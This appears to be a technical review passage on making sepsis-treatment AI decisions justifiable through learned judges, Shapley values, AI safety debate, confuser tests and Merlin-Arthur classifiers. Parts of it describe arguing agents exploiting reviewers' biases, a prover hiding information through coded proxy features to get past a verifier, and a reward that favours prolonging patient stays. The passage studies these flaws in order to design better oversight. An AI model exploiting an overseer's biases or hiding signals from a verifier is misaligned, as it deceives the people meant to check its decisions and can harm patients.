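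Mechergui and Sreedharan also built an algorithm that works backwards from a reward function to the states a person might want the agent to visit or avoid. When the agent can't satisfy all of these possible wishes at once, the algorithm asks the person about the ones causing the problem. In grid worlds of up to 144 squares, it needed about 1 to 14 questions on average. A comparison method that turned the same possible wishes into rewards without asking questions violated about 1 to 6 expectations per problem. However, the algorithm had a considerable advantage, because the researchers gave it the human's mistaken beliefs as an input and answered its questions using the true specification of the task instead of asking a person.

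### The judge model

For the sepsis task, Sukovic and Radanovic chose recorded practice as their standard. Each example in their training data contains a state s, two different actions a₀ and a₁, and a label p, which is 0 if a₀ is better justified and 1 if a₁ is.

For each pair, the researchers took the action that the doctor had recorded, drew a second at random from the other 24, and assumed that a reviewer would always prefer the doctor's. No one judged any of the pairs, so the data contain no case in which someone looked at a set of evidence and decided which dose it supported.

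The judge is a neural network with two layers of 256 units. To score an action, it receives three lists of numbers:

- the values of the evidence items, in a list of 44 where every hidden feature is set to zero
- a mask of 44 ones and zeros that marks which features are shown
- the action, in a list of 25 with a one in its position and zeros elsewhere.

Without the mask, the network could not tell a hidden feature from a reading of zero, such as no urine output. Sukovic and Radanovic report that adding the mask made training more stable.

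Its output is a single score, J(a, e), for action a given evidence e. The network scores each of the two actions separately. Sukovic and Radanovic then convert the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(a₀ ≻ a₁ | e) = exp J(a₀, e) / (exp J(a₀, e) + exp J(a₁, e))

The left side is the probability that a₀ is the better justified action. Suppose the judge sees six readings and scores a higher vasopressor dose at 1.2 and the current dose at 0.4. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32 and 1.49, so the probability that the higher dose is better justified is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 0.69.

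Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −[p · log P(a₁ ≻ a₀ | e) + (1 − p) · log P(a₀ ≻ a₁ | e)]

If the doctor had given the higher dose, the loss in the example would be −log 0.69, or 0.37. If she had kept the current dose, the loss would be 1.17, and training would change the network more. The researchers draw new random evidence for every batch of examples, so training pairs the same decision with many different sets of six features.

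### What the scores mean

A perfectly trained judge would learn from these data to score a dose by how often doctors gave it to patients with the same readings. Suppose that, among patients with the same six readings, doctors chose the higher dose 20% of the time and the present dose 9% of the time. Each dose is equally likely to be drawn as the random alternative to the other, so the higher dose is labelled as preferred in 20 out of 29 pairs that contain both (69%). The scores that best fit the data reproduce this ratio. Such scores are a reasonable guide to what is justified if doctors usually treat well, but they penalise correct doses that doctors rarely use.

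The scores also only compare actions with each other. If the network added 10 to all of them, every probability and loss would stay the same, so no particular score means that an action is justified. Suppose a patient is already overloaded with fluid, and the two actions are to give him a lot more or a huge amount more. The judge may still favour one of them with a probability of 0.9. Training it to recognise that neither is acceptable would require a separate verdict on each action, which these data do not contain.

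When Sukovic and Radanovic trained the judge on four random features instead of six, its accuracy fell from 65% to about 59%. These low figures have at least two possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. Any one feature, such as systolic blood pressure, appears in only 14% of random sets of six, so random evidence often omits important features. Doctors may also have treated patients with the same readings differently, in which case no judge could always predict their choices.

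The accuracy also depends on the rival action. A random rival is often a poor option that few doctors would consider, which makes the comparison easy. Sukovic and Radanovic tried two other ways of forming pairs:

- *Exhaustive* pairing compares the doctor's action with all 24 alternatives. This gives the judge the most information, but the researchers call the resulting dataset unrealistically large. For the whole set of patients it would contain about 5.8 million comparisons, far too many for real reviewers.
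- *Offset* pairing compares the doctor's action with a neighbouring one, in which the fluid level, the vasopressor level or both differ by one step. Doctors are more likely to disagree about these pairs, and they were the hardest for the judge.

Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the pairs, but Sukovic and Radanovic consider the resulting judges about equally capable. All three versions use the doctor's recorded action as the correct answer, so comparing them tests how the choice of rival action affects the judge, but not whether the doctor's action is a good standard.

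### Asking people for their reasons

Collecting judgements from real people is slower, but people can say why they prefer one option. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use these reasons, which they call "justifications", in a method called DROPJ. The justifications go from the reviewer to the program, the opposite direction to the evidence in the sepsis work.

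DROPJ was tested on a simulated racing car that should cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. A program first learns a simulator from recordings of past drives. A person drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes, occasionally going off the road on purpose. She then compares pairs of short clips from those drives. For each pair, she says whether each clip is safe, and she gives a preference only if she judges both safe.

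Her answers determine a label μ, which replaces the p in the cross-entropy loss and can take values between 0 and 1:

| Answers about the two clips | Label μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and she prefers the first | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both are safe and she prefers the second | 0.25 |
| Only the second is safe | 0 |

The reward model scores each clip by adding up the rewards it predicts for the clip's steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first clip is preferred. A label of 0.75 trains the model towards a probability of 0.75, which it reaches when the first clip's score is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The probability can never reach 1, so a label of 1 keeps pushing the two scores apart. When the predicted probability starts at 0.5, the push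 from a safety reason (label 1) is also twice as strong as the push from an ordinary preference (label 0.75). Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the learned rewards put safety first. It shows that training favours safety, but it can't guarantee how the car will drive.

Reviewers give a separate verdict on each clip, which the sepsis data lack. But two unsafe clips then get the same label, 0.5, as two equally good ones, so a model trained on such a pair alone could not learn that both clips were unacceptable.

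Kazantzidis and colleagues describe only two labellers in their user study, the first of whom answered 500 queries in a little over an hour. Answering with reasons took an average of 7.9 seconds per query, compared with 7.4 for preferences that allowed ties. In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends, and it covered significantly less track than the car trained on preferences with ties. The car trained on the second labeller's answers never touched the grass in its tests and covered about as much track as the first labeller's. The significance tests compare repeated drives by a few trained cars, so they can't measure how much results would vary between labellers.

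The benefit was less clear when the researchers added potholes and other cars to the track. They gave each kind of danger its own weight and let the most serious danger in a clip determine its label. Giving all the dangers more weight than ordinary preferences led to fewer collisions with cars but more driving on grass and over potholes. Lowering the weight for collisions also caused the car to hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. Such weights could cause similar trouble in sepsis treatment, since fluids and vasopressors both affect blood pressure and changing one alters the need for the other.

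### Disagreement and belief bias

The second labeller also answered the first labeller's queries, so Kazantzidis and colleagues could compare their answers. The labellers disagreed on about 2% of the queries in which at least one clip was unsafe, and on about 23% of the rest. These percentages exclude the 210 of 600 queries that one or both labellers skipped. Some of the skipped clips contained errors from the learned simulator, but others were hard to judge, so the labellers would probably have disagreed more if they had been required to answer every query.

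The difference between the two rates matters because the errors have very different effects. When the researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about safe pairs, the car trained with reasons drove only slightly worse. When they changed answers about unsafe clips, it tolerated error rates of up to about 10% but failed above 15%. So a judge for a medical task could probably tolerate disagreement among doctors over two acceptable doses, but would be much more sensitive to disagreement about which doses are dangerous.

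Before modelling what drivers expect, Kulkarni and colleagues asked their 20 raters eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, and dropped two on which opinion was divided. One was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. Dropping these questions keeps the model consistent, but it provides no standard for cases where people disagree, which are often those where a reviewer most needs a justification.

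The Bradley-Terry model averages the disagreement instead. If seven out of ten doctors prefer the higher dose, the best fit is a probability of 0.7. The model would reach the same figure if every doctor were unsure and chose the higher dose seven times out of ten. In the first case, there may be two schools of thought about the treatment, and a justification that satisfies one may never satisfy the other. In the second, better evidence might persuade everyone. Sukovic and Radanovic avoid the problem by assuming a single preference for each state, and they acknowledge that several raters would bring more variability. (Studies of physicians, discussed below, measure how much they vary.)

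A reviewer may rate an argument by how plausible its conclusion seems instead of by how well the evidence supports it. This tendency is called *belief bias*. A doctor who already thinks that her patient needs fluid may find almost any six readings a good case for giving it, and may dismiss a strong case against it. Sukovic and Radanovic cite psychological research showing that the bias grows when people have little time. Annotators are often short of time, and so is a doctor who has a minute or two to accept or refuse a dose.

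Belief bias would be especially harmful in training data for a judge, because the judge is supposed to learn how evidence changes a verdict. If the doctors had made up their minds before seeing the evidence, their answers would mostly reflect their prior opinions. Researchers could check for this by asking each doctor to choose a dose before and after seeing the evidence. They could also give some doctors evidence for one dose and others evidence for its rival, and see whether the verdicts differ. They can't study the bias with the synthetic sepsis data, because the label for each pair was fixed before any evidence was drawn.

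A biased judge would also affect the agents that learn from it. Sukovic and Radanovic warn that arguing agents might amplify the reviewers' biases or learn to exploit them. If doctors readily accepted any argument for giving more fluid, a policy rewarded for winning their approval would learn to recommend more fluid, even to patients it would harm.

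## Selecting the evidence for one decision

The sepsis judge can score any six readings from a patient's record, but a designer still needs a way to choose them. One approach ranks the features by how much each contributes to the program's output and takes the top six. Another trains a model to search for the set the judge scores best. A third uses a debate, in which two models pick readings to support competing actions and each can respond to the other's choices.

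### Ranking features by their Shapley values

The usual way to measure a feature's contribution comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide credit fairly among players who produce a result together. His method is to imagine the players joining one at a time, note how much the result changes when each one joins, and average over every possible order. The Shapley value of player i is

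φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of players, v(C) is the result that a group C produces without the others, and |C| is the size of the group. The sum runs over every group that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so whatever order the parties join in, the second to join turns a failed vote into a successful one. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

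When a program makes a decision, the players are the features, and v(C) is the output the program would give from only the features in C. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the program's output with all the features and its output with none.

Shapley values depend on which output v measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier researchers had applied the formula to reinforcement-learning agents without working out what the results meant. In one of their examples, an agent should always move north on a small grid. It can expect a return of 8 from either square in one row and 9 from either square in the next. If it knew neither coordinate, the predicted return would be 8.5. Learning that it is in the row with the lower return reduces the prediction to 8, so the row has a Shapley value of −0.5.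 But the agent would go north anyway, so knowing the row doesn't affect how well it does.

The same thing could easily happen with a sepsis policy. A high creatinine reading might have a large Shapley value for Q because it predicts a poor outcome on any dose. The doctor would then learn that her patient is very ill, but not which dose to give. A designer could avoid this by explaining the difference in Q between two doses. This takes no new method, because a reading's Shapley value for the difference is its Shapley value for one dose minus its Shapley value for the other.

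One can also apply the formula to the probability that the policy chooses a particular action. Suppose a car turns right at a junction because of a road sign, but turning left would have been just as quick. The sign gets a lot of credit for the turn, although it didn't affect the journey's length. To measure a feature's effect on results, Beechey and colleagues hide it from the agent in the present state only, let the agent act normally afterwards, and see how the return changes. By this measure, the road sign's value is zero.

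Their later paper calls these three predictions, behaviour and outcomes, and combines them in a framework named SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). At the car's second junction, a left turn earns 9 points and a right turn takes it off the map, so a car that guessed would average 4 points, 5 fewer than one that turned left. If the car uses only the direction on the sign, the direction gets credit for all 5 points. If the car could also have worked out the turn from the distance on the sign, the direction and the distance get 2.5 points each.

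To calculate any of these values, a designer has to decide what the policy would do with a feature missing. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, replaces the missing feature with values from other cases and treats the features as independent. For a sepsis patient, this can produce the same impossible combinations of blood pressures as a search for counterfactual states. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over states that agree with the known features. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the policy never uses if it is correlated with one the policy does use.

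Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for 44 features, which form about 17.6 trillion subsets, so programs estimate the values from samples. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends SVERL with models trained across states, so the program doesn't have to start the estimation again for every decision.

Even with accurate values, the six highest-ranked features may not make the best set of six. Systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure carry much the same information, so each gets only part of the credit for it. All three might still take up half the list. Or each share might be too small to make the list, and the doctor would see no blood pressure reading.

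A feature's usefulness also depends on which other features accompany it. Beechey and colleagues studied a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and then deliver him. Knowing the destination made the agent perform worse on average, because when it didn't also know the passenger's location, it tended to drive to the destination first. A reading can mislead a reviewer in the same way. Low urine output may look like a reason to give more fluid if she doesn't know that the patient has already retained nine litres.

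### One agent searching alone

A designer can deal with overlapping readings by scoring whole sets of evidence. Sukovic and Radanovic trained what they call an isolated agent to do this. It is separate from the treatment policy and only chooses readings that support an assigned action.

The agent picks its readings one at a time. Its network has two layers of 512 units and receives the patient's state, the assigned action and a mask of the readings shown so far. Of the 44 features, it gives each one not yet shown a probability of being picked next. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes a policy in small steps towards choices that earned more reward, and used the judge's score for the assigned action as the reward.

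This reward has a weakness because the judge's scores are meaningful only relative to each other. An agent that maximises one action's score might pick readings that raise the scores of all 25 actions together, which would do nothing to separate that action from its rival. The agent's evidence did separate them, so the weakness was probably minor here.

A more basic problem is that selected evidence can favour a different action from the full evidence. Suppose a doctor is choosing between actions A and B, and the chart has four relevant items. Two favour A, with scores of +2 and +1, and two favour B, with scores of −3 and −1. The doctor adds the scores and chooses A if the total is positive. An advocate for A, allowed to show only two items, will show +2 and +1, which total +3, so the doctor would choose A. All four items total −1, so a doctor who saw the whole chart would choose B.

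Training the advocate better wouldn't help, because it has already found the best possible evidence for A. If it had been assigned B, it would have shown −3 and −1 and won by 4, so the verdict depends entirely on which action the advocate is assigned.

### Where debate comes from

An obvious remedy is to let someone argue for the other side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

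In their example, two agents recommend a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to hear every fact about either place. If both agents play well, each raises the point that most weakens the other's case, so the traveller can judge this single line of argument in place of all the others the agents could have followed.

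The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. It classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels chosen at random from the bright parts of the image, and 48.2% of the time with four.

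In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing bright pixels, and the judge then chose between their two digits. Both players picked their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of continuations before every move, rather than with a trained model. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when the players revealed six pixels and on 85.2% when they revealed four.

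The judge had an easier task in the debates, since it compared two digits instead of ten. But the researchers also made the honest player's task hard by running a debate against each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

Requiring the liar to name its digit at the start helped the honest player a great deal. Without that requirement, any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The order of play mattered less. With six pixels and a lie fixed in advance, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

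Debate can expose a false claim only if the rules allow the evidence that refutes it. In this game, most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8, because the honest player could reveal only bright pixels and so could not show a dark one where an 8 would have a stroke.

Later work extended the idea. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier. Language models can also debate in ordinary sentences, as discussed below.

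### The debate game for a treatment decision

Irving and colleagues suggested holding one debate for every action when an agent must act in a changing environment. Sukovic and Radanovic built a debate game of this kind for sepsis treatment, in which one arguing agent defends an action a and the other defends a competing action a′ for the same patient. Each arguing agent must defend the action it is assigned, whereas in the original proposal both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

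The agents take turns showing readings from the patient's record until each has shown three. Either agent may show any feature that has not yet appeared. Both agents see the whole state and everything shown so far, while the judge sees only the six readings.

The game forms a tree that starts from an empty set of evidence, and each branch adds one unused reading. There are 44 choices at the first turn, 43 at the second and so on, which makes about 5.1 billion possible sequences of play. The order of the readings does not affect the judge, so these sequences lead to only about seven million different final sets.

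At the end of each path, the agent defending a receives the payoff

- +1 if J(a, e) > J(a′, e)
- 0 if J(a, e) = J(a′, e)
- −1 if J(a, e) < J(a′, e)

where e is the final set of evidence. Its opponent receives the opposite. In the experiments, draws occurred only when the two actions were the same.

A strategy σ specifies which reading an agent will show next, for every set that could already be on the table. The value of the game is

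max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of the first agent's payoff

We find it by assuming that the second agent will make the most damaging replies it can, then looking for the first agent's best strategy against them. Because neither agent has hidden information, there is always a pair of fixed strategies where neither can gain by changing its own.

The four-item example can be solved by hand. Suppose each advocate shows one item and A's advocate goes first. If A's advocate shows +2, B's replies with −3 and the total is −1. If A's advocate shows +1, the same reply makes the total −2. Showing either of B's items would be worse still for A. B therefore wins whatever A's advocate does, which matches the verdict based on all four items. B also wins if B's advocate goes first.

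When scores are added together, as they are here, an advocate only has to pick the largest remaining item in its favour, and a designer could get the same result by sorting. Debate becomes more useful when one reading changes the meaning of another. If an advocate cites low urine output as a reason to give more fluid, an opponent who reveals the nine litres of retained fluid undermines that argument and also adds a point for restricting fluid. A good arguing agent has to avoid readings that an opponent can turn against it.

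### Training the arguing agents

A computer could solve one sepsis debate exactly by scoring all seven million final sets. Doing so for each of the roughly 240,000 recorded decisions would take more than a trillion scores. Sukovic and Radanovic instead train networks that can play the debate for any patient and any pair of actions. These networks have the same design as the isolated agent's, but they learn from the win, draw or loss at the end of a debate.

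In *self-play*, the agent practises against an earlier version of itself:

1. The program makes a frozen copy of the agent to serve as the opponent.
2. It gives the two of them a patient's state and two competing actions to defend, and picks at random which one starts.
3. They take turns until six readings are on the table, and the judge's scores decide the payoff.
4. PPO updates the agent but leaves the copy unchanged.
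5. After 100,000 steps of training, the program replaces the copy with the current agent and begins again. It does this 500 times.

An agent trained this way could learn to beat its own recent habits and still be weak against an unfamiliar opponent. *Maxmin* training tries to prevent this by using separate networks for the two sides. In each round, the main agent trains for 4,000 steps, and then the opponent trains against that version of it for 100,000 steps. The opponent trains longer so that it can find nearly the most damaging replies, which approximates the inner "min" in the formula. The main agent then has to learn to defend against this much stronger opponent. This cycle also repeats 500 times.

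Neither method guarantees the exact solution. A network may miss a reply that a full search would find, especially for an unusual patient.

### One strong item against several weak ones

Even a perfectly played debate can give the wrong verdict if it is too short. Suppose one item favours A with a score of +3 and four items favour B with −1 each. The five scores add up to −1, so B is the better choice. But in a two-turn debate, each advocate can show only one item, so the total is +2 and A wins.

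In the patients whose low blood pressure doctors had tolerated, the low pressure might be one strong reason to give a vasopressor, and each reassuring reading only a modest reason to wait.

A longer debate eventually corrects the mistake. Suppose the chart also has plenty of neutral items with a score of 0, so A's advocate always has something harmless to show:

| Turns | A's advocate shows | B's advocate shows | Total | Result |
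|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | −1 | +2 | A wins |
| 4 | +3, 0 | −1, −1 | +1 | A wins |
| 6 | +3, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | Draw |
| 8 | +3, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | B wins |

Six turns, the number in the main sepsis experiments, would be two too few.

The holiday debate avoided this problem because a single fact about passports could settle it. Irving and colleagues recognise that arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are harder to debate, since an opponent can attack each piece separately. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A blood pressure reading can't come with such a statement, but designers could instead offer items that combine several facts. The sepsis data already contain a few, such as the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure).

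### Testing the evidence with a confuser

Sukovic and Radanovic ran 1,000 debates for each agent on patients not used in training. When the isolated, self-play and maxmin agents chose six readings to support the doctor's action with no opponent, each raised the judge's accuracy from 65% to nearly 90%.

Calling this result "accuracy" overstates it, because the agents knew which action was correct and argued only for that one. The test didn't measure how often the same agent could have won by arguing for the random alternative, and in the four-item example an unopposed advocate can win for either side.

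In the second test, the researchers froze each agent and trained a separate agent, a *confuser*, to argue against it, rewarding the confuser for turning the judge towards the other action. The self-play and maxmin agents took turns with their confusers, each side showing three readings. The isolated agent had to show all three of its readings first, and the researchers had trained it for this with a judge that scored sets of three.

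With the confuser present, the judge favoured the doctor's action in about 85% of debates when either debate-trained agent defended it, but in 38% when the isolated agent did. The 85% is the more informative of the paper's main figures because both actions had an advocate. It suggests that the doctor's action was usually easier to defend to this judge than a random action.

The isolated agent had a harder test because it couldn't respond to anything its confuser revealed. Sukovic and Radanovic therefore also tested an agent that had learned to choose all six readings alone but now took turns with its confuser. It did even worse, so taking turns is evidently not enough if the agent has never practised against an opponent.

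They did not report the reverse test, in which a debate-trained agent shows three readings and then has to stop. That test would be closer to bedside use, where the doctor sees a fixed set of readings on the screen and the program cannot respond to anything else she later finds on the chart.

Shorter debates gave similar results. Four chosen readings raised the judge's accuracy to almost 90%, and the pattern with a confuser, where each side showed two readings, was also similar. A few strong readings therefore seem to decide most of these comparisons, and cases like the one with four weak items may be uncommon. But the rival actions were random and often poor, and weak evidence probably matters more when two doses are both reasonable.

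The researchers also tried using the difference between the judge's two scores as the reward. The agents did about as well as before without a confuser and slightly worse with one, although a reward that reflects the size of an agent's lead might be expected to speed up learning. One possible reason is that this reward encourages an agent to extend a lead it already has instead of learning to win close debates.

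A confuser can also miss a refutation that exists. The confuser's network had 256 units per layer, half as many as the arguing agents' networks, so a stronger opponent might have pushed the 85% lower. When the first three readings are fixed, a trained confuser is unnecessary. An opponent can choose three of the remaining 41 features in only 10,660 ways, so a computer could run the judge on every combination and check whether any of them would reverse its verdict.

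### The comparison with SHAP

Sukovic and Radanovic also tested Shapley values as a source of evidence. They used SHAP to rank the features behind the decisions of several treatment policies and showed the judge the top six. Over 1,000 comparisons, the judge was about 70% accurate, only five percentage points better than with random readings. It did better with evidence from the arguing agents, which in this test were debate-trained and argued for both actions.

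The comparison is uneven because only the arguing agents were trained against this judge. Its scores determined their rewards, so they had many chances to learn which readings affected its judgments. SHAP received no information about the judge. It identified the features that influenced the policy, and a reading can strongly influence a policy without persuading anyone that the dose is right.

The result shows that a good explanation won't necessarily serve as a justification, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are a poor way to select evidence. One could test them more fairly by calculating them for the difference between the judge's scores for the two actions, so that the ranking reflects how the evidence affects those scores. The judge would first need training on evidence sets of every size, because the Shapley formula uses all of them and this judge was trained on sets of six.

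Another fair test would show both kinds of evidence to a second, separately trained judge that had not been used to select either kind. This would help show whether the arguing agents had found readings that any sensible reviewer would accept or had exploited peculiarities of one network. A panel of doctors would be a better test of this than a second network.

### What Merlin-Arthur classifiers guarantee

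These results all measure how evidence affects a judge, but they don't prove that the evidence is informative about the correct answer. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) designs a related game and gives such a proof for it, under certain assumptions.

The game has three players. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of an image and has to decide which of two classes the image belongs to. Merlin selects a part to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects one to lead him to the wrong class. Arthur sees one selection at a time and doesn't know whose it is. He may also answer "Don't know!".

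Two measurements on test data describe how well this works. *Completeness* is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's selections. *Soundness* is how often he avoids naming the wrong class from Morgana's selections, so "Don't know!" counts as a success.

Completeness alone proves little because Arthur and Merlin could develop a code. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn to get every answer right, although neither patch reveals anything about the picture. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur sky from a picture of a boat. To stay sound, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both patches, so Merlin has to show parts of the boat or island instead.

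The guarantee concerns *precision*, the probability that another image containing the same selected part belongs to the same class. If Arthur fails on at most a fraction ε_c of Merlin's selections in either class, and Morgana fools him at most a fraction ε_s of the time, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ·ε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κ·ε_s/(α·B))

B is the ratio between the sizes of the two classes. The *relative success rate* α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed when the parts that work for Merlin are available to both. If Morgana searches poorly, α is small and the guarantee weakens, since Arthur may seem sound only because nobody challenged him properly.

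The remaining term, κ, is the *asymmetric feature correlation*. Wäldchen and colleagues explain it with fourteen imaginary pictures. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one picture with six different fruits. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, plus one with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish to indicate the first class and a fruit to indicate the second. This fails only for the two pictures with six items, so Arthur does well and Morgana can rarely fool him. But each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class. Here κ is 6 because each set of six items is together in one picture in one class and spread over six pictures in the other.

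Suppose both error rates are 5%, the classes are equal in size and α is 1. The formula then guarantees a precision of at least 90% if κ is 1, but only 71% if κ is 6. Nobody can yet confirm that a given dataset has a small κ. The researchers prove that κ can't exceed the number of selections possible in one case, but for six readings out of 44 that limit is seven million, which would make the guarantee worthless. In their experiments on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always stayed above the bound they calculated by assuming that κ and α were moderate.

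They also tested whether the game could expose a hidden bias. Using census data, they trained Arthur to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When they trained without regard to soundness, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required high soundness, Merlin showed sex openly again despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, he hid it, Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, and the discrimination stopped. An auditor could use this method to check a hiring system if the auditor's Morgana is as capable as the system's Merlin.

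The proof doesn't apply to debate, because a debate judge sees both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of numbers. The pair (3, 4) belongs to one class and (3, 2) to the other, and the full set of pairs follows the same pattern, so a single number doesn't reveal the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur assumes the largest pair that fits. For (3, 4), Merlin shows 3 and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). If Morgana reveals the 4, Arthur simply sees the whole pair. Morgana therefore can't stop Arthur from getting the right answer, even though Merlin's number carries no information about the class.

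The sepsis judge is less exposed to such codes. It learned from random readings before the arguing agents existed and stayed fixed while they trained, so it had no opportunity to agree on a code with them. But the task breaks other assumptions of the proof. There are 25 actions instead of two classes, and doctors may treat identical readings differently, whereas the proof requires one correct class for each case. (*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same framework and has Merlin select from encoded concepts instead of raw pixels, but the original guarantees it restates are for two classes.)

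No one has measured the sepsis judge's soundness either. In the confuser test, the judge always received the confuser's readings together with the defender's. To measure soundness, researchers would have to give it six readings that an unopposed agent had chosen to support the wrong action. They would also have to add a "neither dose" output, because the current judge must always favour one of the two.

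## Training the policy to make decisions that can be justified

An arguing agent can only use what is on the patient's chart. If the policy recommends a dose that none of the 44 features support, a more skilful arguing agent won't help, and the policy itself has to change. Sukovic and Radanovic therefore train a second treatment policy, which is rewarded in part for choosing doses that win debates.

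### The mixed reward

At every step, this justifiable policy receives

r = (1 − λ)·r_task + λ·r_debate

Here r_task is the ordinary sepsis reward. The debate reward, r_debate, is +5 if the action wins a debate against a rival action, −5 if it loses and 0 if it draws. The debate coefficient λ sets the balance between the two rewards. At λ = 0 the agent learns the baseline policy, and at λ = 1 it learns from the debate reward alone.

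The rival action is the dose that the baseline policy, which was trained without regard to justification, would recommend for the same patient. The judge's scores only compare actions, so the new policy's action needs a rival, and a random one would often be so poor that beating it would prove little. If the new policy beats the baseline, it has found a better-supported alternative. An agent that copies the baseline draws every debate, so departing from the baseline is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's expected reward.

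One drawback of this comparison is that a dose slightly better justified than the baseline's earns the same 5 points as one that is far better justified. Another is that the agent's rewards add up over the whole stay, so it gains from reaching states where the baseline's poor choices are easy to beat.

Longer stays also increase the total reward, because each step adds another debate. If λ is 0.5 and the agent wins every debate, then before discounting and the small penalties for organ failure and lactate, a patient who goes home after five steps adds 20 points (7.5 for survival and 12.5 for debates). One who dies after twenty steps adds 42.5 (−7.5 for death and 50 for debates). The reward therefore gives the trained policies an incentive to prolong stays, though it is hard to tell from old records whether they would.

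There is a standard way to add intermediate rewards without such side effects. As Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) recount in *medR*, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a designer can safely add a term of the form

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score for how good a state is. Over a whole stay these terms cancel, leaving only the scores of the first and last states, and the best policy remains the same. The debate reward can't take this form, since its purpose is to change which policy is best.

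### Learning from recorded treatment

Nobody can let an untrained program experiment on patients, so the agent learns from the hospital records. Each recorded step contains a state, the doctor's action, the reward and the next state. Sukovic and Radanovic use a version of Q-learning that repeats this cycle 25,000 times:

1. Draw 256 recorded steps, favouring those where the network's estimate of Q was furthest off.
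2. Replace each recorded reward with the mixed reward.
3. Calculate a target for each step, r + γ·Q′(s′, a*). Here a* is the action that the network rates highest in the next state, and Q′ is the value that a second, slower-changing copy of the network gives it.
4. Adjust the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target.
5. Move the copy a thousandth of the way towards the network.

The copy reduces overestimation, which tends to occur when the same network both picks the best next action and estimates its value. The network has two layers of 128 units and splits Q into a value for the state and an advantage for each action.

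The debate in step 2 concerns the dose the doctor gave, because the records don't show what any other dose would have done. This missing information is a problem for any method that learns from records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained sepsis policies on the same database and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors hardly ever try on them, as possibly better. A debate reward could help correct this particular mistake, since a judge trained on doctors' choices should favour treating these patients.

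### What a value of λ means

At λ = 0.5, justification can add more to the total reward than survival, even though the two are weighted equally. The policy earns 15 points once for survival, but 5 points at every step for winning a debate. Over an average stay of thirteen steps, winning every debate adds 32.5 points after weighting, compared with 7.5 for survival (both undiscounted).

| λ | Survival | Thirteen won debates | Gain in survival that one won debate can outweigh |
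|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.25 | 16.25 | 5.6 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 16.7 percentage points |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 48.75 | 50 percentage points |
| 1 | 0 | 65 | any gain |

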